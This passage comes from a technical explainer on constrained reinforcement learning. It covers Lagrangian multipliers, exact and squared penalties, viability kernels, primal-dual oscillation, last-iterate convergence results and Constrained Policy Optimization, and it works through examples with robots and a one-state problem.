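The theorem applies when the agent can choose from a very broad class of policies, but a neural network of fixed size can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that the zero-gap result holds approximately when the parametrisation is rich enough.

A poor parametrisation can create a large duality gap. Suppose the agent in the one-state example can only represent the deterministic policies, p = 0 and p = 1. One of these two policies always maximises L, so the dual function is unchanged and its minimum is still 0.3. But the only feasible policy is now p = 0, which has zero reward, so the gap is 0.3.

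Paternain and colleagues also warn that a zero gap does not make every problem solvable. With a single cost, the dual problem is to find the lowest point of a convex curve in one variable, but computing each point on that curve requires finding an optimal policy for the reward r − λc. An algorithm that gets stuck in a poor local optimum computes the wrong value of D and may then move the multiplier in the wrong direction.

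### Why the right multiplier may not be enough

Strong duality means that the optimal value of the constrained problem equals the minimum of D, but it doesn't determine which policy an algorithm will find once λ is fixed. In the one-state example, the policy maximises (1 − λ)p, since 0.3λ is constant. The agent therefore takes the risk every time if λ is 0.99 and never if λ is 1.01. When λ is exactly 1, every probability from 0 to 1 gives the same score, so the algorithm may return any of them, not necessarily the desired 0.3.

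The correct multiplier does not encode the limit. Raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles how often the best policy takes the risk, but λ* remains 1, so no fixed λ can specify which of the two limits the agent should obey.

Moskovitz and colleagues call the attempt to solve a CMDP this way the "scalarization fallacy". They argue that some CMDPs have only random optimal policies, whereas every ordinary MDP has at least one deterministic optimal policy. An ordinary MDP can have random optimal policies too. At λ = 1, for example, the random policy p = 0.3 is optimal for the penalised reward, but it ties with deterministic policies that break the limit or earn nothing. Ding and colleagues also call it defective to fix the multiplier, even at its optimal value, and treat the problem as a standard MDP.

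Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the best constrained policy can depend on where episodes start. Suppose a robot starts each episode in room A or room B. In both rooms the risky action costs 1, but it earns 2 in room A and only 1 in room B. If every episode starts in B, a limit of 0.3 on the average cost per episode allows the robot to take the risk there 30% of the time. If half the episodes start in A, the robot does best to take the risk 60% of the time in A, which uses the whole allowance, and never in B, even though the rewards and costs in B are the same as before. A penalised robot with λ = 1.5 always takes the risk in A and never in B, however often it starts in each.

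The shortcut works for some problems, depending on the shape of the return-cost frontier. In a finite CMDP with one cost, the frontier consists of straight segments that meet at corners. If the limit falls inside a segment, every point on that segment has the same penalised return at λ*, so they tie. If the limit falls at a corner, a deterministic policy attains the optimum, and a range of multipliers selects its cost. In the one-state example, the corners are at the ends of the frontier. With a limit of 0, any λ above 1 gives the right answer, and with a limit of 1 or more, any λ from 0 up to 1 does. Moskovitz and colleagues mention this exception for limits near the lowest or highest attainable value. They saw it in a simulated walker that had to keep its height below a threshold, where only intermediate thresholds were difficult.

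A smoothly curved frontier causes no ties either. On the torque frontier, 25% torque is the only solution at λ = 2, and small errors in λ have small effects. A multiplier of 1.9 gives about 28% torque, and one of 2.1 gives about 23%. In the one-state example, an error of the same relative size moves the agent from one extreme to the other. Tasks with continuous actions may have frontiers closer to the curved kind, so this jump can happen but should not be expected on every robot.

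Some algorithms also smooth the problem by adding an entropy bonus, a reward for acting randomly. If the bonus has weight τ, the best policy in the one-state example takes the risk with probability 1/(1 + e^((λ−1)/τ)). With τ = 0.1, a fixed λ of about 1.085 gives the desired 30%. Ding and colleagues add such a bonus, together with a term in λ², to make the solution unique. However, the entropy bonus changes the problem slightly, and the λ needed depends on the weight of the bonus as well as on the limit.

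### Charging only for the excess

An exact penalty charges for cost only when it exceeds the limit. The agent maximises

J_R(π) − κ max(0, J_C(π) − d).

In the one-state example, the penalised objective is p − κ max(0, p − 0.3). Below p = 0.3 the penalty is zero, so taking more risk always raises the objective. Above 0.3, each extra unit of p adds 1 to the return and κ to the penalty, so taking more risk lowers the objective if κ is above 1. For any such κ, the objective peaks at exactly p = 0.3, and a larger κ makes the peak sharper without moving it.

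| Coefficient | Best p when all cost carries the penalty | Best p when only the excess does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Any value from 0 to 1 | Any value from 0.3 to 1 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.3 |

The designer no longer has to find the multiplier precisely. Any κ above it works, at least in principle.

However, a designer cannot implement this penalty by rewriting the reward of single steps or episodes, because the maximum applies to the policy's expected cost. In the one-state example, an episode's cost is always 0 or 1. If the designer penalises each episode for its own excess over 0.3, a risky episode loses 0.7κ and a safe one loses nothing. The expected score is p(1 − 0.7κ), which again leads to always taking the risk or never taking it. The learning algorithm therefore has to estimate J_C(π) and compare it with the limit, as a multiplier update does.

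Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to PPO in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, P3O, uses the latest batch to estimate how far the new policy's cost would exceed the limit, and adds κ times any excess to the loss. They state in their first theorem that the penalised update problem has the same set of solutions as the constrained one if κ is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier.

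The theorem is false when κ equals the multiplier. In the one-state example, P3O's update problem is the original problem plus a constant, and its multiplier is 1. At κ = 1 the objective is flat from 0.3 to 1, so an agent that always takes the risk scores as well as the constrained optimum. The proof in the supplement starts from the assumption that an infeasible policy is best under the penalised loss, and derives a contradiction from the fact that the constrained optimum has a loss at least as low. This is a contradiction only if the loss is strictly lower. The proof is valid when κ is strictly above the multiplier. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*, state their version of the result with this strict inequality.

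The proof also needs a multiplier for which the constrained optimum maximises the Lagrangian and λ(J_C − d) is zero. This second condition matters more in practice, because nobody sets κ to exactly the multiplier. No such multiplier exists when there is a duality gap. If the agent can represent only p = 0 and p = 1, the dual's best multiplier is still 1, but κ = 1.2 gives the risky policy a score of 1 − 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.16, above the safe policy's 0. A finite κ still works, but it has to exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so a designer who relied on the multiplier would have set it too low.

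A policy that receives no penalty below the cost limit should end up with a cost close to that limit, and P3O's reported results are consistent with this. On a task in which a four-legged robot runs in a circle with a cost limit of 50, P3O finished with a cost of about 46 and a return of 254, while PPO-Lagrangian finished with a cost of 28 and a return of 190. On a second task with a limit of 0.5, P3O's average cost was 0.51. These results are averages over five random seeds, and the intervals for PPO-Lagrangian on the first task are wide.

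A squared penalty is smoother than one with a kink at the limit, but it is not exact. In the one-state example, p − κ max(0, p − 0.3)² has its maximum at p = 0.3 + 1/(2κ). A κ of 10 gives 0.35, a κ of 100 gives 0.305, and no finite κ gives 0.3. The slope of a squared penalty is zero at the limit, so the penalty cannot offset the reward for going slightly over.

Gao and colleagues argue that a linear penalty is too weak to bring a policy back quickly from a severe violation, so they use the squared form far above the limit, the linear form close to it and an equal mixture in between. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, instead combine a learned multiplier with a squared penalty on the excess. The multiplier provides the slope that the squared penalty lacks at the limit. They prove that adding the squared penalty does not change the solutions of the first-order optimality conditions.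 In the one-state example with λ = 1, the squared penalty breaks the ties above 0.3, but the policies from 0 to 0.3 still score the same.

### When the limit is zero

If costs are never negative and the limit is zero, the excess over the limit is the cost itself. The exact penalty κ max(0, J_C − 0) then equals κJ_C, an ordinary fixed penalty. A large enough κ may therefore work for a designer who wants no failures, even though a fixed penalty fails for a limit of 0.3.

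In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved this for a state-wise constraint, under which a system must never enter a set of failure states. The viability kernel is the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. A robot driving on a shelf is in the kernel. Once it has gone over the edge, it has left the kernel even though it has not yet failed, because nothing it does can prevent it from hitting the floor.

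Inside the viability kernel, the constraint only removes the actions that lead out of it. This leaves an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with fewer actions, which has a deterministic solution. The agent never needs to randomise to reach a permitted level of failure exactly, because no failure is permitted. A fixed penalty for failure gives the same solution if it makes every path out of the kernel worth less than staying inside.

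The theorem requires that the dynamics are deterministic and that there is a maximum time T_f between leaving the kernel and failing. It then gives a finite threshold above which every optimal controller of the penalised problem is both safe and optimal for the constrained one. If the agent discounts a reward t seconds away by e^(−t/τ), the threshold in continuous time is

p* = (Rτ − V_min) e^(T_f/τ) − Rτ.

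R is the highest reward rate available after leaving the kernel, and V_min is the lowest value that the best safe controller attains over all viable states. Even after discounting, the penalty must outweigh whatever the agent could gain between leaving the kernel and failing, so the required penalty grows exponentially with the time to failure.

Massiani and colleagues calculate the required penalty for a robot on a shelf with a badly chosen reward, which is −1 per second on most of the shelf and +1 per second while falling. With τ = 1 and the shelf dimensions in their plots, the penalty must exceed 4.4 if the fall lasts one second and 295 if it lasts five.

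The reward function matters as much as the timing. In a simplified satellite that must hold its distance from a planet without crashing or drifting away, they computed the optimal values numerically on a grid. When the only reward was 1 for reaching the target state, any positive penalty was enough. When they instead gave the reward for being near the right distance at any speed, the satellite could also earn it while heading quickly towards failure, and the necessary penalty rose to 111. Many real reward functions have this defect to some degree, because designers add intermediate rewards to speed up learning.

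Massiani and colleagues draw the same conclusion about non-zero limits that the one-state example supports. Their example allows a small discounted risk of failure, and the best policy within that limit takes the dangerous action 10% of the time. Only a penalty of 10 makes that policy optimal, but it makes every other policy optimal too. They conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks in which some risk is acceptable.

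### Rare violations and the order of the quantifiers

A counterexample from 2026 seems to contradict the theorem. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposal for enforcing rules on AI agents while they run, considers a safe action with reward 0 and a risky action that usually earns G. With probability ε, the risky action instead breaks a rule that must never be broken and incurs a penalty M. Its expected reward is

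(1 − ε)G − εM,

which is positive whenever ε < G/(G + M). For any finite penalty, a sufficiently rare violation therefore leaves the risky action optimal. If G = 1 and M = 1,000, the agent takes the risk whenever the chance of a violation is below about one in a thousand.

Both results are correct because Massiani and colleagues find a large enough penalty for a given environment, while Besanson finds, for any given penalty, an environment in which it is too small. For a fixed ε in the counterexample, any M above G(1 − ε)/ε is large enough. With G = 1, this threshold is 99 when violations occur once in a hundred attempts and 9,999 when they occur once in ten thousand. The threshold grows without limit as ε approaches zero, so no single penalty is large enough for every ε. A designer can therefore calculate a safe penalty if and only if they know a positive lower bound on the violation probability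 of every forbidden action.

Besanson's accompanying proposition can also be read as the stronger claim that in some settings no finite penalty works. The two-action example does not prove this, but a small change to it does. Suppose a driver can choose any speed, and the speed with crash probability ε earns a reward of √ε. With a penalty of M per crash, the best choice is ε = 1/(4M²). A penalty of 10 gives a crash probability of 0.25% and a penalty of 1,000 gives one in four million, but no finite penalty gives zero. This is because the reward gained per unit of risk grows without bound as the risk approaches zero, as it does on the torque frontier at a limit of zero.

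The assumptions of Massiani and colleagues exclude such cases. In a deterministic system, an action either leads out of the viability kernel or does not, so an agent cannot choose an action with an arbitrarily small chance of failure. The maximum time to failure also prevents the agent from postponing a failure until discounting makes the penalty negligible. Massiani and colleagues expect their results to extend to noisy systems if some controller can still avoid failure regardless of the noise. If none can, a limit of zero is infeasible, and a very large penalty makes the agent minimise its risk of failure almost regardless of how well it performs the task. Their paper leaves open whether a finite penalty is sufficient for neural network controllers, because the network's errors can mix the values of safe and unsafe states.

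### What very large penalties do to learning

In all these theorems, a penalty above the threshold does no harm, but the theorems describe only optimal policies. They don't justify choosing an enormous penalty for an agent that has to learn its policy from samples.

With G = 1, ε = 0.001 and M = 2,000, Besanson's risky action has an expected reward of about −1, so the agent should avoid it. Yet a batch of 100 attempts has a 90% chance of containing no violation, in which case the action appears to earn 1 every time. Measuring the expected reward to within a standard error of 0.5 takes about 16,000 attempts, each of which may break the rule. Learning a multiplier also requires enough samples to detect a rare cost, so it doesn't avoid this problem.

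Large penalties also make the critic harder to train accurately, because it must represent values in the thousands near danger and differences of about 1 everywhere else. An error of 1% in the large values can exceed the entire reward. Massiani and colleagues compare this to the ill-conditioning that very large penalties cause in classical constrained optimisation. Besanson also notes that the reward signal becomes numerically worse as M grows.

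A large penalty on the excess has similar effects. Zhang and colleagues show that P3O's worst-case approximation error grows in proportion to κ√δ, where κ is the penalty weight and δ measures how far the new policy has moved from the one that collected the data. To double κ without increasing the worst-case error, the algorithm must cut δ to a quarter of its value. P3O can start with a small κ and raise it gradually to a maximum, or keep κ fixed and rescale the advantages to a standard size so that one value suits many tasks.

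Large penalties also discourage exploration, as Gao and colleagues observe and the untrained robot in the previous section illustrated. Massiani and colleagues expect the best choice in practice to be the smallest penalty that is large enough. The exponential term in their threshold suggests that a smaller penalty can be enough if it is applied earlier. For the robot on the shelf, a penalty applied when it goes over the edge can be much smaller than one applied when it hits the floor.

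## What convergence proofs say about meeting the limit

With a learned multiplier, the designer doesn't have to find the right coefficient in advance, but training has to bring the policy and λ to the right values together. Researchers have proved several versions of this convergence. In some proofs the final policy meets the limit, but only after infinitely many updates, while in others only an average over all the policies from training meets it.

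### RCPO's two theorems

The first theorem of Tessler and colleagues covers a version of RCPO without a critic. Its main conditions concern the learning rates at update k, which are η₂(k) for the actor and η₁(k) for the multiplier:

Σ η₁(k) = Σ η₂(k) = ∞, Σ (η₁(k)² + η₂(k)²) < ∞, and η₁(k)/η₂(k) → 0.

The infinite sums let the parameters move any distance, and the finite sum of squares makes the effect of sampling noise die out. The last condition makes the multiplier update ever more slowly relative to the policy. Rates of k^−0.6 for the policy and k^−0.9 for the multiplier would satisfy all these conditions. If the noise and the parameters also stay bounded, then by the theorem the policy and λ converge with probability 1 to a fixed point, a pair that neither update would change.

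A fixed point can still exceed the limit if λ has reached its maximum value. A lemma therefore removes the maximum and assumes that every local minimum of the cost is within the limit. A policy is at a local minimum if no small change to its parameters lowers the cost. As long as the cost is above the limit, λ rises. Eventually the penalty becomes much larger than the reward, and the actor's updates almost exclusively reduce the cost until it reaches a local minimum, which is within the limit by assumption. The second theorem adds the critic and makes the corresponding assumption about the discounted cost used to train it.

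The proofs guarantee convergence only to a local solution. For example, a robot may stand still because any small change to its movements would make it fall and lose reward. Standing still uses no torque, so the robot meets its torque limit and the multiplier λ falls to zero. Training has then reached a feasible fixed point, even though the robot hasn't learned to walk.

The guarantee is also asymptotic, so it does not bound how many updates the policy needs to get close to feasible. It does not strictly cover the walking-robot runs, because it requires the ratio of the actor's learning rate to the multiplier's to grow without bound, and in those runs the ratio stayed at about 600.

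Neither theorem bounds the cost during training. A multiplier that starts at zero can rise only when the cost exceeds the limit, so the excesses must add up to at least λ*/η before it reaches a value λ*. In the one-state example from the previous section, λ* is 1 and no policy can exceed the limit by more than 0.7. With η = 0.1, at least 15 policies must therefore break the limit before λ reaches 1.

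RCPO may stop at a local minimum of the cost that violates the constraint. Suppose a robot has fallen on its back and uses 30% torque to struggle, and every small change to its movements would use more. No value of λ will get it down to a limit of 25%. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases the constraint is only a regularising term, whose maximum strength is the cap on λ.

### Circling the solution

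In the one-state example, the agent takes a risky action with probability p, which is also its expected return and its expected cost, and the limit is 0.3. A simultaneous gradient step on p and λ gives

p ← p + η(1 − λ), λ ← λ + η(p − 0.3).

At λ = 1, every p gives the same penalised return, but only p = 0.3 also keeps λ unchanged. Training therefore has to reach the solution (p, λ) = (0.3, 1).

Let x = p − 0.3 and y = λ − 1 be the distances from the solution in each direction. A step replaces x with x − ηy and y with y + ηx. The squared distance becomes

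(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²),

because the cross terms cancel. The distance from the solution therefore grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) at every step, unless clipping intervenes to keep p between 0 and 1 or λ above 0. With η = 0.1 and a start at p = 0.5 and λ = 1, the pair moves as follows.

| Updates | p | λ | Distance from the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.200 |
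| 16 | 0.29 | 1.22 | 0.217 |
| 32 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.235 |
| 47 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.253 |
| 63 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.274 |

p and λ circle the solution because each update depends on the other quantity's current value. While p is above 0.3, λ keeps rising. By the time p has come down to 0.3, λ is far above 1, so p continues to fall. After 63 updates, the pair has completed one circle and is 37% further from the solution than at the start. With η = 0.01, a circle takes about 628 updates, and the distance still grows, but by only 3%.

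At update 92 the step would take p below 0, so clipping holds it at 0 until λ falls back to 1. From then on p swings between 0 and about 0.65 indefinitely. Moskovitz and colleagues cite a general result that gradient steps of this kind diverge on the objective xy for any positive learning rate, and the Lagrangian here is −xy plus a constant.

Slowing the multiplier down, as RCPO does, flattens the circle into an ellipse. With the shrinking rates k^−0.6 and k^−0.9, λ converges to 1, but p keeps swinging between 0 and about 0.6. The one-state problem satisfies all the listed assumptions of the first RCPO theorem, so it is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. The proof treats the policy as already settled at the best response to the current λ. This works if the best response changes smoothly with λ, as on the torque frontier, where it is (10/λ)². But in the one-state problem, the best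 response jumps from p = 1 to p = 0 as λ passes 1.

### Good averages and mixture policies

The 63 policies of the first turn take the risk with an average probability of 0.2998, almost exactly the limit, although 31 of them exceed it. This is not a coincidence. Every update changes λ by η times the excess, so over T updates the average excess is

(λ_T − λ_0)/(ηT),

or less if clipping has held λ at zero. As long as λ stays bounded, the average excess cannot remain above zero, however wildly the policies swing.

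A similar argument covers the return. Moskovitz and colleagues describe the Lagrangian as a game between the policy and the multiplier. If both sides use "no-regret" algorithms, which over time do about as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight, the averages of their choices converge to a solution. Gradient steps with suitable step sizes have this property. For a CMDP, this requires averaging the state-action frequencies, because averaging the action probabilities in each state can give a much worse policy, as in the example of the robot at the stream.

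The agent can obtain the averaged frequencies by following a mixture policy. It saves every policy from training, draws one at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. The expected return and cost equal the averages over training.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that a mixture needs a lot of memory and meets the limit only on average over the random draw of a policy. A policy network for a small simulated robot may have a few thousand parameters, so storing a thousand copies is easy. A model with seven billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a thousand copies take 14 terabytes. The agent also has to keep drawing policies from the mixture for its average to meet the limit. If a manufacturer drew one of the 63 policies above and installed it in every machine, there would be a 49% chance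 that the whole fleet exceeded the limit.

Averaging the networks' parameters would save the memory but lose the guarantee. Suppose a policy has one parameter z and takes the risk with probability 1/(1 + e^−z). Two policies with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.59 have an average of 0.30, but averaging their values of z gives a probability of 0.11. Two policies with probabilities of 0.41 and 0.99 have an average of 0.70, which meets a limit of 0.7, but averaging z gives 0.89, which breaks it. Moskovitz and colleagues saw the same failure on a two-state problem where the agent could choose the rewarding action at most half the time. The average converged when they stored the policy as a table, but averaging the parameters of a neural network did not work.

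### Errors that cancel

Averages hide violations because safe policies offset unsafe ones. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, point this out for the usual measure of cumulative violation, which Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta used in 2020. For policies π_1 to π_K it is the signed sum

Σ (J_C(π_k) − d).

An overly cautious policy contributes a negative term. A stricter measure counts only the excesses:

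Σ max(0, J_C(π_k) − d).

For the 63 policies of the first turn, the signed sum is about −0.01 and the strict sum is about 4.7. Going by the signed sum, the agent seems to have stayed within its limit throughout training, but it broke the limit in about half its updates, by 0.15 on average. If the cost is the number of pedestrians a car hits, policies that stay under the limit do not make up for those that exceed it.

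The strict sum measures how much the expected cost exceeds the limit during training. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) bounds this sum for problems small enough to store in a table. According to Tran and colleagues, the paper's method regularises both the policy and the multiplier.

Even a small strict sum does not guarantee that the final policy is feasible. Suppose an algorithm takes the risk every time at updates 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and stays within the limit at all other updates. It breaks the limit only 20 times in a million updates, so its average excess is tiny. But if training stops at update 524,288, the designer deploys a policy that always takes the risk.

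### How to make the last policy converge

A last-iterate guarantee applies to the single policy held at the end of training. Most methods with such a guarantee modify the update in one of three ways.

An entropy bonus removes the jump in the policy's response to λ. With the bonus of weight τ = 0.1 from the previous section, λ ≈ 1.085 gives p = 0.3 in the one-state example, and an error of 0.01 in λ changes p by about 0.02. The response is still steep, since λ = 1 gives p = 0.5 and λ = 1.2 gives p = 0.12. A smaller bonus distorts the original problem less but makes the response steeper. With τ = 0.01, setting λ 0.01 too low raises p from 0.3 to 0.54.

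The bonus also makes the updates spiral inward instead of outward. Close to the solution, with τ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the distance to it shrinks by about 1.9% per update on average, whereas without the bonus it grew by 0.5%. After a full turn, about 30% of the distance remains. The updates spiral inward only if η stays below about 4.8τ, so a smaller bonus requires smaller steps.

A second kind of regularisation acts on the multiplier. The algorithm adds (τ/2)λ² to the Lagrangian, which changes the update to

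λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + η(p − 0.3).

Each update now pulls λ slightly towards zero, which damps its swings. But λ stops changing only when the excess p − 0.3 equals τλ, so the policy settles above the limit. With both regularisers at τ = 0.1, the one-state agent takes the risk about 40% of the time, compared with 31% at τ = 0.01.

RPG-PD, Ding and colleagues' regularised algorithm, uses both terms and the same learning rate for the policy and the multiplier. They suggest correcting the remaining violation by training against a slightly tighter limit than the real one. In the example with τ = 0.1, an internal limit of 0.19 gives p = 0.30. They prove that, for a small enough target error, some amount of tightening makes the policy meet the real limit from some update onwards while keeping its return close to the best. The designer still has to find the right amount.

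Optimistic updates avoid this bias. Instead of the current gradient g_k, the algorithm uses

2g_k − g_{k−1},

which adds the latest change in the gradient as a forecast of the next one. If λ has been rising, the policy responds as though it had already risen a little further. In the one-state example with η = 0.1, the distance to the solution shrinks by about 0.5% per update, so each turn leaves about 73% of it. The pair converges to p = 0.3 and λ = 1 exactly, because at the solution both gradients are zero and the forecast adds nothing.

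Moskovitz and colleagues prove that making only the multiplier's update optimistic, which would conveniently leave the reinforcement-learning algorithm unchanged, fails on some problems. In the one-state example, the policy and multiplier keep circling the solution at nearly the same distance. Their algorithm, ReLOAD, therefore uses optimistic updates for both. They prove that its last iterate converges when it works directly with state-action frequencies.

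OPG-PD, the optimistic algorithm of Ding and colleagues, updates the policy itself. It takes a trial step using the previous gradient, computes the gradient at the point it reaches, and then uses that new gradient to take the real step from the original point.

Lu and colleagues start from dual descent, which has two loops. The inner loop solves the entropy-regularised problem almost completely for the current λ. The outer loop then measures the resulting policy's cost and updates λ once. In the one-state example with η = 0.1, the multiplier's error near the solution shrinks by 21% per outer update, and p and λ don't circle the solution because p never lags behind λ.

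Their algorithm finishes by training a policy from scratch with the final λ held constant. This step is an ordinary fixed penalty with an entropy bonus. It avoids the ties between policies that make a fixed multiplier fail on its own, but λ must be accurate because small changes in it can change the policy sharply.

### How many updates the proofs require

The table compares how many updates each method needs to bring both the shortfall in return and the excess cost below ε. Õ omits logarithmic factors. All these results are for finite problems with exact gradients, so the counts don't include the episodes an agent would need to estimate the gradients.

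| Method | Loops | Updates for error ε | Factor for ten times the accuracy | Must every state be a possible starting state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLOAD, Moskovitz and colleagues | One | No general rate | – | No |
| RPG-PD, Ding and colleagues | One | Õ(1/ε⁶) | 1,000,000 | Sources disagree |
| OPG-PD, Ding and colleagues | One | O(log²(1/ε)) | Small | Yes |
| Dual descent, Lu and colleagues | Two | Õ(1/ε²) | 100 | No |
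| One policy step per update of λ, Lu and colleagues | One | Õ(1/ε⁵) | 100,000 | No |
| The same, with an accurate first policy, Lu and colleagues | One | Õ(1/ε^3.5) | About 3,200 | No |

The polynomial rates in the table follow from the regularisation. Each update removes a fraction of the remaining error roughly equal to the multiplier's step size times its regularisation weight, so the number of updates needed is about one divided by that product. RPG-PD uses a step size proportional to ε⁴ and a weight proportional to ε², so it needs about 1/ε⁶ updates. The two-loop method of Lu and colleagues can make both proportional to ε, so it needs about 1/ε².

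OPG-PD's rate looks far better than the others, but its constant depends on the problem, and Lu and colleagues note that it may be unbounded. The proof also assumes that all optimal policies share the same state-visit frequencies and that an episode can start in any state. Lu and colleagues call this last condition coverage and consider it impractical. For example, a robot that always starts upright on the same spot violates it. They list RPG-PD's tabular result as needing coverage too, but Ding and colleagues say it doesn't.

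Ying, Ding and Lavaei had already reached Õ(1/ε²) in 2022 with a two-loop method, but they needed coverage and a more complicated acceleration scheme. Lu and colleagues reach the same rate without either, though like the others they assume Slater's condition.

Practitioners mostly use one loop because nearly solving the inner problem before each change in λ is cumbersome. Lu and colleagues show that a single policy step can be enough. When λ changes only slightly, so does the best policy for it, so one step from the previous policy can get close to the new best one. If the first policy is close to the best one for the initial λ, each further step roughly squares the remaining error, up to a constant. With K policy steps per multiplier update, the rate becomes Õ(1/ε^(2+3/2^K)). The exponent is 3.5 for one step, 2.75 for two and about 2.4 for three, so a few extra steps give most of the benefit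 of a full inner loop.

Small experiments broadly agree with these results. On a problem with one state and two actions, Lu and colleagues found that an unregularised primal-dual method oscillated while their own method converged. In the comparison by Ding and colleagues, the ordinary method's last policy violated the limit. RPG-PD's early oscillation died away, and OPG-PD hardly oscillated. The PID method of Stooke and colleagues was also stable, but its return was far below the optimum.

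### Learning from episodes in large problems

An agent that starts without knowing its environment has to explore it, and the number of episodes matters more than the number of updates. Tran and colleagues prove a last-iterate guarantee for this setting that extends to large structured CMDPs. In the simplest kind, the rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in a known set of features, so the number of episodes needed depends on the number of features instead of the number of states.

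Their algorithm uses the same two regularisers as RPG-PD. It is also optimistic, but in a different sense from ReLOAD, in that it adds a bonus to its value estimates where it has little data, which encourages it to try unfamiliar actions. The constraint estimates get this bonus too, so the agent treats unfamiliar behaviour as safer than the data justify and may break the limit by trying it. The guarantee covers only the policy the algorithm returns, not the ones it tries while learning.

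For a tabular problem, the bound is Õ(1/ε⁶) episodes if the agent reuses all its earlier episodes and Õ(1/ε¹⁰) if it collects a fresh batch for every update. Tran and colleagues put Müller and colleagues' bound at Õ(1/ε¹⁴). Much of the improvement comes from a tighter analysis of the bias. Because the excess at the regularised solution is exactly τλ, as in the one-state example, the weight τ can be proportional to ε, whereas the earlier analysis needed it to be proportional to ε².

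In general, any algorithm needs at least about 1/ε² episodes, which is still far below the proven upper bound. The upper bound also doesn't predict how long a real agent must train, because it contains the episode length to the sixteenth power even in the better case, where the policy class represents every update exactly. For episodes of only ten steps, that factor is 10¹⁶. In a synthetic problem with 15,000 policy updates, the regularised method oscillated much less than the unregularised version.

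### Neural-network policies

Tessler and colleagues state their theorems for any parametrised policy, including a neural network, but the guarantees are local and asymptotic and have the gap described above. The second theorem also assumes that the critic converges because the Bellman update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two value estimates closer together. This holds when the values are stored in a table, but a neural critic trained on its own predictions can diverge.

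The last-iterate results with explicit rates mostly extend no further than log-linear policies, which score each action by a weighted sum of fixed features and turn the scores into probabilities. A neural network is log-linear if training changes only its last layer. For this class, Ding and colleagues' rate of 1/ε⁶ still holds if the approximation errors are no larger than about ε⁸, and Lu and colleagues' rate of 1/ε^3.5 holds if the features can represent action values to within about ε⁴. For a target error of 0.1, these tolerances are 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, ignoring constants.

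Tran and colleagues allow more general critics, but their actor is also log-linear. Both they and Lu and colleagues leave neural networks to future work. The survey of earlier rates by Lu and colleagues includes two for more general policies. Montenegro and colleagues obtained 1/ε⁶ in 2024, and Mondal and Aggarwal obtained 1/ε⁴ in 2026 for a single constraint. Both results assume that every small change in the parameters changes the action probabilities by some minimum amount. Even log-linear policies violate this assumption, as does any network with redundant weights.

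The deep version of ReLOAD has no convergence proof either. It keeps a copy of the previous value network so it can compute the old and new estimates on the same batch of experience and combine them into the optimistic update. Moskovitz and colleagues report that this greatly reduced oscillations in their simulated control tasks, but they acknowledge the lack of theory as a shortcoming of their analysis.

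## Methods for constraints that must hold in every state or at every update

A multiplier can keep the average within its limit and still allow regular violations. In the one-state example, the best policy under a limit of 0.3 takes the risky action in 30% of episodes. If that action is a collision, the robot meets its limit despite colliding that often. A designer who cannot accept any collisions has to apply the limit to something other than the average.

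Setting the limit to zero does this for the final policy, but it doesn't protect the robot while it learns. Suppose a delivery robot reaches two corridors that look the same to its sensors. One leads to its destination and the other to a staircase it will fall down. If the robot turns left with probability q, it falls with probability q when the stairs are on the left and 1 − q when they are on the right. At least one of these probabilities is one half or more, so no learning algorithm can guarantee a risk below one half on the first run for both layouts. A multiplier doesn't help, because the data used to update it contain no information about the stairs until the robot has fallen.

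To do better, the robot needs knowledge from a source other than trial and error, such as a map, a sensor that detects drops or a route that someone has already tested. The robot can repeat a tested route forever without falling, but it will never find out that way whether the other corridor is a safe shortcut.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep the expected cost near or below its limit after every update. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, they start from the problem that an algorithm has to predict the cost of a new policy before running it. The exact difference in cost between a new policy π′ and the current policy π is

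J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

where A_C is the cost advantage under the current policy, and the expectation is over the states and actions of the new one. The algorithm has no data from the new policy's states, so CPO averages over the states that the current policy visited. This is accurate to first order when the two policies are similar.

CPO keeps them similar with a trust region, which limits how far one update can move the policy. The distance is the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how differently two policies choose actions in the same states. Each update solves the problem

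maximise E[A_R(s, a)] subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and KL(π, π_k) ≤ δ.

Solving this directly is impractical for a neural network. CPO therefore replaces the return and the cost with linear approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one. If x is the change in the network's parameters, the problem becomes

maximise g·x subject to J_C(π_k) − d + b·x ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ,

where g and b are the gradients of the return and the cost, and the matrix H describes how quickly the divergence grows in each direction.

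Suppose a walking robot's policy has only two parameters, speed and posture. One unit of speed adds 4 to the return and 1 to the cost, while one unit of posture adds 3 to the return and nothing to the cost. If H is the identity matrix and δ is ½, the step can be at most 1 unit long. The best step depends on how close the current cost is to the limit.

| Cost before the update | Step (speed, posture) | Predicted change in return | Multiplier | Predicted cost afterwards |
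|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 below the limit | (0.8, 0.6) | +5 | 0 | 0.1 below |
| 0.6 below | (0.6, 0.8) | +4.8 | 1.75 | At the limit |
| At the limit | (0, 1) | +3 | 4 | At the limit |
| 0.6 above | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 6.25 | At the limit |
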